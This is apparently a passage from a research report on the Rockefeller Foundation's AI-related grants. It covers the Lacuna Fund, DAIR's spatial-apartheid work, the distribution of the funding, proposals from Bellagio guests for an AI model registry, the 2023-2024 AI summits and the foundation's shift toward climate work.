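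Each call for proposals covered one subject, such as African agriculture. Applicants had to be headquartered in the region where they would collect the data or have a substantial partnership with an organisation there. They also had to consult the affected communities, plan for the data's upkeep and publish the results openly unless this would harm someone or breach privacy. A technical advisory panel of specialists in machine learning and the call's subject reviewed the applications and recommended which to fund. A steering committee set priorities, according to Meridian Institute's *Lacuna Fund*. The first call drew over 100 applications for 11 grants. The second drew over 50 and led to projects in 29 African languages.

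One of the first 11 projects was Eyes on the Ground, in Kenya. ACRE Africa, which insures small farmers, and the International Food Policy Research Institute used smartphones to gather location-tagged photographs of crops in 11 counties. An insurer that relies on satellite data can pay a farmer whose crop is fine or refuse one whose crop has failed, a mismatch known as basis risk. Photographs from the field help to correct the insurer's estimates. Lilly Waithaka, a data analyst at ACRE, told data.org that the pictures let the company adjust its insurance models and see how farmers manage their land. ACRE helped to gather the data for its own business, so the project had a user from the start. The data.org account has no figures on whether payouts became more accurate.

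Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers on an East African maize project labelled only 2,000 of 10,000 fields by hand and trained a model to label the other 8,000. However, the model repeats any consistent mistake in the first 2,000 labels. *Reflections from Lacuna Fund Evaluation 2020-2022* says that the model can now be applied to any field, but this is doubtful for fields that look different from those in East Africa.

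### What the evaluators found

Between January and August 2023, evaluators based in the Global South studied the fund's first three years. They drew on 59 grantees, 13 outside experts, 48 users and more than 130 documents. By then the fund had invested about $9.4 million in 59 projects across 54 countries, with the most projects in Uganda, Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania. Languages received $2.3 million, agriculture $2.2 million, climate and energy $2.1 million, equity and health $1.6 million, and climate and health $1.2 million. Women led 34% of the projects.

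Seventeen projects had finished. Teams had published more than 30 datasets, which users had downloaded over 407,000 times and researchers had cited 19 times. Kencorpus, a collection of text and speech in three Kenyan languages, accounted for more than 312,000 of the downloads, or about three-quarters. Automated programs can download a file many times without anyone using it, so citations are better evidence of use. There were far fewer citations than downloads, but many of the datasets were new and had had little time to be cited.

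In interviews, 11 grantees described building models with their data, and the evaluators classed five cases as "integrated", three in agriculture and two in health. These are the best evidence that the datasets had any effect. Grantees also reported new skills, further funding and spin-off training. One said that two medical-imaging groups had sponsored a summer school where students learned to build models from the project's dataset.

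The evaluators also found practical problems. Datasets took longer to build than the fund had expected, and payments did not match the projects' milestones well. Plans for keeping the data available were weak, partly because Africa had no platform of its own for distributing it. Some teams had no clear idea who would use what they had made. Meridian staff had noticed the same problem and told data.org that teams needed more help turning datasets into working models.

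The published summary scores the fund on principles such as equity and quality from one to three, where one means "average", two "above average" and three "good", so nothing could score as poor. The evaluators interviewed few users compared with the number of downloads, and the summary in one place calls them "potential dataset users". It doesn't compare the fund with anything else, so it cannot show which datasets researchers would have built anyway. It says only that benefits to communities will take time.

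By July 2025 the Lacuna Fund had paid for over 75 datasets, but only 44 were available on its website (Lacuna Fund, 2025). Some of the others may have been unfinished, or the teams may have withheld them for privacy reasons.

### Bias research and the apartheid grant

In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022), Zia Khan said that AI systems harm marginalised groups more than others, but that these groups have less influence on how the systems are developed. Black in AI, which helps Black researchers enter the field, was to build a new network of scholars and engineers. Black in AI already had 5,000 members in more than 50 countries, so its size can't be used to measure what the $300,000 achieved.

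The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) was a few months old. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and co-founder of Black in AI, had started it in December 2021 to do research outside the technology companies. In its early years DAIR worked through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages grants for a project. The sponsor, Code for Science & Society in Oregon, announced the arrangement in *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*.

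DAIR almost certainly received the Rockefeller Foundation's $500,000 grant of June 2023. The foundation's grant entry, *Code for Science & Society*, doesn't mention DAIR, but it describes research using AI and satellite images to study the lasting effects of apartheid in South Africa. DAIR's *Impacts of spatial apartheid* describes the same work in similar words, and an earlier Rockefeller Foundation grant to the same sponsor was explicitly for DAIR. Including that earlier grant, the foundation would have given DAIR about $700,000. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $2.1 million in two grants through the same sponsor, as core support that DAIR could spend as it chose.

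The project began in response to a flaw in South Africa's census, which groups wealthy suburbs with townships, the poor and mostly Black areas that apartheid created, as formal residential neighbourhoods. The government uses the census to allocate spending, and the combined figures obscure the townships' needs. Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a township, and colleagues collected government data on building locations and millions of satellite images, then trained models to label land as wealthy, non-wealthy, non-residential or vacant, according to MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024).

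In January 2024 DAIR gave the data to the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African policy institute, which used it to advise the government on budgets for HIV treatment. This is the clearest case of results from the foundation's AI grants reaching a government, though MIT Technology Review reported no change in a budget. The team had been building the dataset for three years by January 2024, so most of the work came before the 2023 grant.

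### Courts, Cape Town and the satellite platform

The $150,000 grant to the Universidad de San Andrés near Buenos Aires was the foundation's most direct support for rules on AI after 2020. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Universidad de San Andres* says the university's centre for technology and society was to write guidelines for the responsible use of AI, including generative AI, by courts in Latin America. The Tinker Foundation's *Are judiciary systems in Latin America ready for AI adoption?* (2020) reports that the centre had been studying AI in the region's courts since at least 2020 with money from another donor, so the Rockefeller Foundation was supporting people who already knew the subject rather than starting the work. In 2024 the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave DataGénero the same amount to extend an AI tool for Latin American courts.

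The San Andrés grant ran until June 2026. The grants to Turn.io, Columbia and Dara.Network date from December 2024, too late to produce anything by the end of that year. Turn.io's grant was for an AI chat system through which people in Cape Town could discuss city services and policies. It is unclear from the foundation's one-line description whether the system would widen participation or only answer routine questions.

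The satellite platform had more time and far more money. It was to combine data on farming, electricity and transport in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda, so that governments and investors could see where a road or power line would help most. In 2025 the foundation credited Atlas AI with accelerating economic development across sub-Saharan Africa, but did not give a figure or name a road or power line. According to the tax return, Atlas AI had spent only $31,417 of its $400,000 grant from January 2024. The foundation checked Atlas AI's reports for that return in June 2025.

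### Who holds the money and who decides

Only two grants in the table, to San Andrés and Turn.io, went directly to institutions in the Global South. They came to $350,000, or 3.5% of the total. Another $8.2 million, or 82%, went to US bodies working on problems of the Global South: Meridian, Code for Science & Society, Columbia, and e-GUIDE with Atlas AI. The remaining $1.46 million went to organisations in richer countries for work at home or on AI in general.

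A recipient's address may not show who did the work or where the money went. Sefala is South African, although her institute's sponsor is in Oregon, and e-GUIDE and Atlas AI had a partner in Rwanda, the Kigali Collaborative Research Centre. Meridian passed most of its money on to others. Seven of the 59 Lacuna Fund projects were based in the US, and five of those collected data in several countries. But even if all the foundation's money to Meridian had reached the Global South, the Global South's share would rise only to about 23%.

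The Lacuna Fund shared decisions with experts from the regions that received grants, who sat on its panels, and Meridian ran the process instead of the donors. Donors still kept some control. A manager of GIZ's AI programme sat on the steering committee, according to Meridian Institute's *Harnessing AI to Tackle Critical Issues in Africa* (2024). The register shows that the Rockefeller Foundation also restricted its second $1 million to datasets for energy planning in Africa and Asia, so local experts could choose among energy projects but could not redirect the money to another field, such as health.

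In July 2025 Meridian handed the fund's leadership and management to institutions in Africa and Latin America. They are the African Centre for Technology Studies, the African language-research group Masakhane, two data-science centres at the University of Pretoria, and Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence. Meridian had talked of regional hubs since about 2022, and the evaluators had recommended them. In its notice of the transfer, the fund thanked its past donors but mentioned no new money for the institutions that took over.

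## Public positions around the AI summits of 2023 and 2024

Most of the foundation's known AI grants date from 2022 or later, when heads of government were starting to take up AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Britain held an AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and a second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024.

In August 2023, three months before the Bletchley summit, the foundation published a special issue of the Bellagio Bulletin, its newsletter for former guests of the centre, on the ethics and governance of AI. The issue is the foundation's fullest known statement on AI in this period. Zia Khan wrote in the opening note that the foundation was "redoubling its efforts around AI", particularly for a future in "the growing shadow of climate change". He did not say what the efforts were, what they would cost or which rules he favoured.

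In an unsigned article in the same issue, the Rockefeller Foundation called for more dialogue and "a set of carefully considered actions", but named none. It had published a list of possible agencies, certificates and audits after the 2020 symposium, so its position had become less specific just as governments were starting to act. The Foundation also stated incorrectly that no country had yet adopted AI regulations, although China had announced a national registry of algorithms in 2021.

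### The guests' views

The specific proposals in the Bulletin came from former Bellagio guests, who spoke for themselves and not for the foundation, though some had financial ties to it. Gillian Hadfield's institute in Toronto had received one of the 2020 governance grants. The Rockefeller Foundation's 2023 impact report, *Learning Today to Transform Opportunity Tomorrow*, lists the institute that Ronaldo Lemos directs in Rio de Janeiro among the organisations funded that year.

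In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Ronaldo Lemos on the Value of Divergent Approaches to Governing AI*, Lemos warns that AI will displace workers in the developing world first, in São Paulo, Nairobi, Maputo and Kerala before New York or San Francisco. He offers no figures, and employers might automate first where wages are highest. But a city that depends on outsourced office work could be badly hurt even if other places automated earlier.

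Lemos also worries that one kind of intelligence will become the standard for everyone. He points out that Brazil's indigenous nations have many ideas of what intelligence is, some drawn from nature. He wants countries to experiment with different rules and watch one another's results, including China's. He also thinks states can do little alone, so the experiments would have to contribute to some kind of cooperation. None of this would save the jobs, and Lemos recognises that an ethical AI could still put people out of work. He raises universal basic income and retraining as possible responses, but only as questions.

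Mary Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft Research, focuses on who gets to use AI and who shapes it. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Mary L. Gray on the Power of AI Access for All*, she argues that new technologies since the telegraph have gone to those with money and power unless people made an effort to spread them. Models also leave out anyone whose decisions produce no digital record, which she says includes many oral cultures and all sign languages. She wants developers to disclose which data they used and excluded, get meaningful consent from the people who supplied it, and keep monitoring a model after its release.

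Gray compares this with medical research, where regulators stepped in after researchers had abused the public's trust. The comparison works better for monitoring than for consent. Participants in a drug trial can sign a form, but developers train large language models on the writing of millions of people, most of whom they cannot identify. Gray does not explain how developers would ask these people for consent or remove the data of those who refused.

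Vilas Dhar, the president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, told the Rockefeller Foundation that developers need to test models' effects on people's lives and communities before release. He does not say who would run the tests or what result would stop a release. Such tests also cover only the uses that somebody has thought of, so they would need to be combined with Gray's monitoring. Dhar's contribution to the Bulletin, also published by the Rockefeller Foundation, is mostly about inequality. He expects many people to find AI too complex and withdraw from public debate, which would leave decisions to those who already have power. His remedies are digital literacy, a more representative workforce and better-informed lawmakers.

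### What a model registry would record

Hadfield's proposal is the most developed of the four. She told the Rockefeller Foundation that countries should, "at a minimum", have national registry offices, so that governments always know who is building powerful AI models. She compared this to registering cars, which states do because cars are dangerous. If officials discovered bad behaviour, they could investigate the developer and perhaps bar it from selling to a particular customer. Licensing and safety tests could come later.

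Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, had set out the details a month before the Bulletin appeared. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly had written for *AI+1*. Their scheme has three parts:

1. The government sets a threshold of size and capability, near and slightly above that of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.
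2. The developer of any model over the threshold must describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the registry in confidence. It keeps the model and the data files themselves.
3. The law forbids anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model of this kind, so customers have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

Hadfield disclosed that she had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. The scheme would have imposed a new but light duty on OpenAI for its next model, because a developer would only have had to file an honest description, whatever it contained.

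*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a longer design that Hadfield co-wrote, adds more fields. Developers would report the computing power used in training, the model's architecture, the hardware, the security measures, any test results and how they monitor the model after release. They would register before public deployment and check their entries twice a year. Developers that failed to comply could be fined a percentage of annual turnover.

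A government would learn a lot from the registry about the few companies at the frontier. If a new model turned out to help people make biological weapons, officials would know whom to call, how the model was secured and what the developer's tests had found. But many harms would not show up in the registry, including most of those the other guests in the Bulletin describe.

The register design of 2024 would mostly exclude small systems. It makes some allowance for specialised models in high-risk fields, such as nuclear security and biotechnology, but a small program that sorts job applicants would probably not qualify. The European Union's AI Act instead registers systems by use, including uses in education, policing and migration. New York City has kept a list of its own agencies' algorithmic tools since a mayoral order of 2019. Both of these registers are more likely than the 2024 design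 to include the kind of system that worried the guests at Bellagio in 2019.

The registry would also miss models that a company keeps to itself. Hadfield told the Bulletin that she wanted to know who was *building* powerful models, but the 2024 design requires companies to register a model only before they deploy it publicly, so a company could train one and use it internally for months without registering it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. That would address this gap because a company would have duties whether or not it released anything, but small systems from small firms would still not be covered.

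Other harms depend on how people use a registered model. If AI displaced call-centre workers in Nairobi, as Lemos fears, the model's registry entry would not change. The registry would record where training data came from and how a developer monitors its model, but not whether anyone had consented to the data's use or what the monitoring found. It would list the tests a developer had run but not require any, so Dhar's demand would need a separate law. The comparison with cars is also limited, because a number plate leads the police to the owner of a car that hit someone, while the registry would lead only to the model's developer.

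Deliberate evasion is harder to judge. Hadfield and colleagues expect that most of those who register will mean no harm, and they see this as a benefit because failure to register would single out the rest for investigation. This works when an unregistered developer has customers who might ask questions, but a group that trained or stole a model for its own use would have no customers.

McKernon and colleagues present a registry as a basis for later regulation and do not claim it would prevent all these harms. They argue that safety tests and standards are too immature for governments to require. That is a reasonable case for starting by collecting information, but it also means the registry's value depends on what governments do next, which the design deliberately leaves open. The foundation's unsigned article reports Hadfield's idea but does not endorse it.

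### The summits and the $200 million pledge

The foundation is not known to have made any statement on the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of confirmed attendees, does not include it, but does include three other funders: the Mozilla Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Group. The participant list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes none of these four funders. That list is much shorter, with nine academic and civil-society bodies against 46 at Bletchley, and it also omits Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, which had sent delegations to Bletchley. The lists do not show whether an absent organisation declined an invitation or never received one, or what it thought of the summits.

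Around the opening of the Bletchley summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that a group of American philanthropies would put more than $200 million into AI in the public interest, according to the Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*. The Rockefeller Foundation was not among the ten signers, which the Ford Foundation listed as the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Democracy Fund, the Ford Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Omidyar Network, Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund.

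The signers agreed on five aims: to protect democracy and rights, use AI to improve people's lives, help workers through the changes AI brings, make models and companies more transparent and accountable, and support international rules. They promised to coordinate their grants and to meet in the new year with people from other sectors to review progress.

It is unclear how much of the $200 million was new. The announcement does not give each foundation's share or a timetable, and it describes the projects as ongoing work that builds on years of investment, so the foundations might have spent some of the money anyway. A funder's absence from the list does not necessarily show a lack of interest in AI, since the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation did not sign either, despite its spending on AI.

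### The turn to climate

The Rockefeller Foundation made its own commitment to a different cause that autumn, pledging $1 billion over five years to work that would expand opportunity and "reverse the climate crisis". Its trustees had approved the plan in June 2023, and Shah (2023) explained it in a letter to staff and partners on 14 September. The Rockefeller Foundation (2023) announced it the next day as the first five-year strategy in its 110-year history. According to Axios' *Rockefeller Foundation to devote $1 billion to climate change* (2023), the foundation had been moving towards climate work for some years. Khan's note in the Bulletin appeared between the trustees' decision and the announcement, which probably explains why he tied AI to climate.

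The plan averages $200 million a year, about as much as the ten other foundations combined had pledged for AI. On 8 November, a week after the Bletchley summit opened, the Rockefeller Foundation (2023) announced the first grants, worth over $11 million, to 25 organisations. None of the grants was for AI governance, but a few involved data science. The non-profit data.org was to identify promising uses of data science against climate change, and the Open Contracting Partnership was to help three Indian states decide what to buy to reduce the damage from disasters.

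The climate strategy also affected the Bellagio Center. According to the foundation's impact report for 2023, 40% of that year's convenings and 22% of residencies were devoted to the climate crisis. AI appears in the report as a tool for particular jobs, but the report contains nothing about AI governance or the summits. The closest thing to a rule for AI is the designers' note that they followed Adobe's guidelines when they used AI to generate the green landscape on the cover.

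In Kenya, the energy company ENGIE Energy Access used Atlas AI's platform to predict where it would find customers for home solar equipment, and its regional sales rose by 48%. In the Indian state of Karnataka, a dashboard combines climate data with other information to predict dengue outbreaks four weeks ahead, with 70% accuracy. BlueConduit used its models to search for lead pipes in more than 100 American communities and water systems.

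These figures are hard to interpret. The Rockefeller Foundation does not say how much ENGIE's sales would have grown without the platform, or how often a simpler forecast would have predicted the dengue outbreaks. It says the dashboard serves over 61 million people, but that figure counts everyone living in the districts covered and does not show how many avoided an infection. The foundation cautions that the report's figures show progress it contributed to, and it does not claim the results as its own.

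The Rockefeller Foundation is more sceptical in a passage of its *2024 Impact Report*. It praises the use of AI to find lead pipes but writes that AI is "not a cure-all" and may widen the gap between those who hold data and those who need it. The foundation had found that data for its health, food and energy work was often outdated, imprecise or inaccessible, sometimes because the owners were protecting privacy or profits. Marietje Schaake had called in *AI+1* for a legal right of access, whereas the foundation asks how it might invest in making data available.

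The Rockefeller Foundation's undated page on its current AI initiative, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Development*, describes a team that helps turn AI into practical applications and build it into climate work across the foundation. The foundation promises "safe, inclusive AI innovations" there without defining safety. To explain why the work matters, the page cites estimates of the jobs AI will create and the money it will add to the economy, but it does not mention the jobs that Lemos expected AI to destroy.

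More recently the foundation has turned to US state governments, announcing the AI Readiness Project for them in November 2025. It has also made "Artificial Intelligence for Good" a theme for convenings at its Bellagio centre, which still hosts discussions about the rules of the AI economy. From 27 April to 1 May 2026, 20 experts met there to consider how to design markets in which both people and AI systems take part (AI Disclosures Project, *Missing Mechanisms for the Future Human+AI Economy*, 2026).
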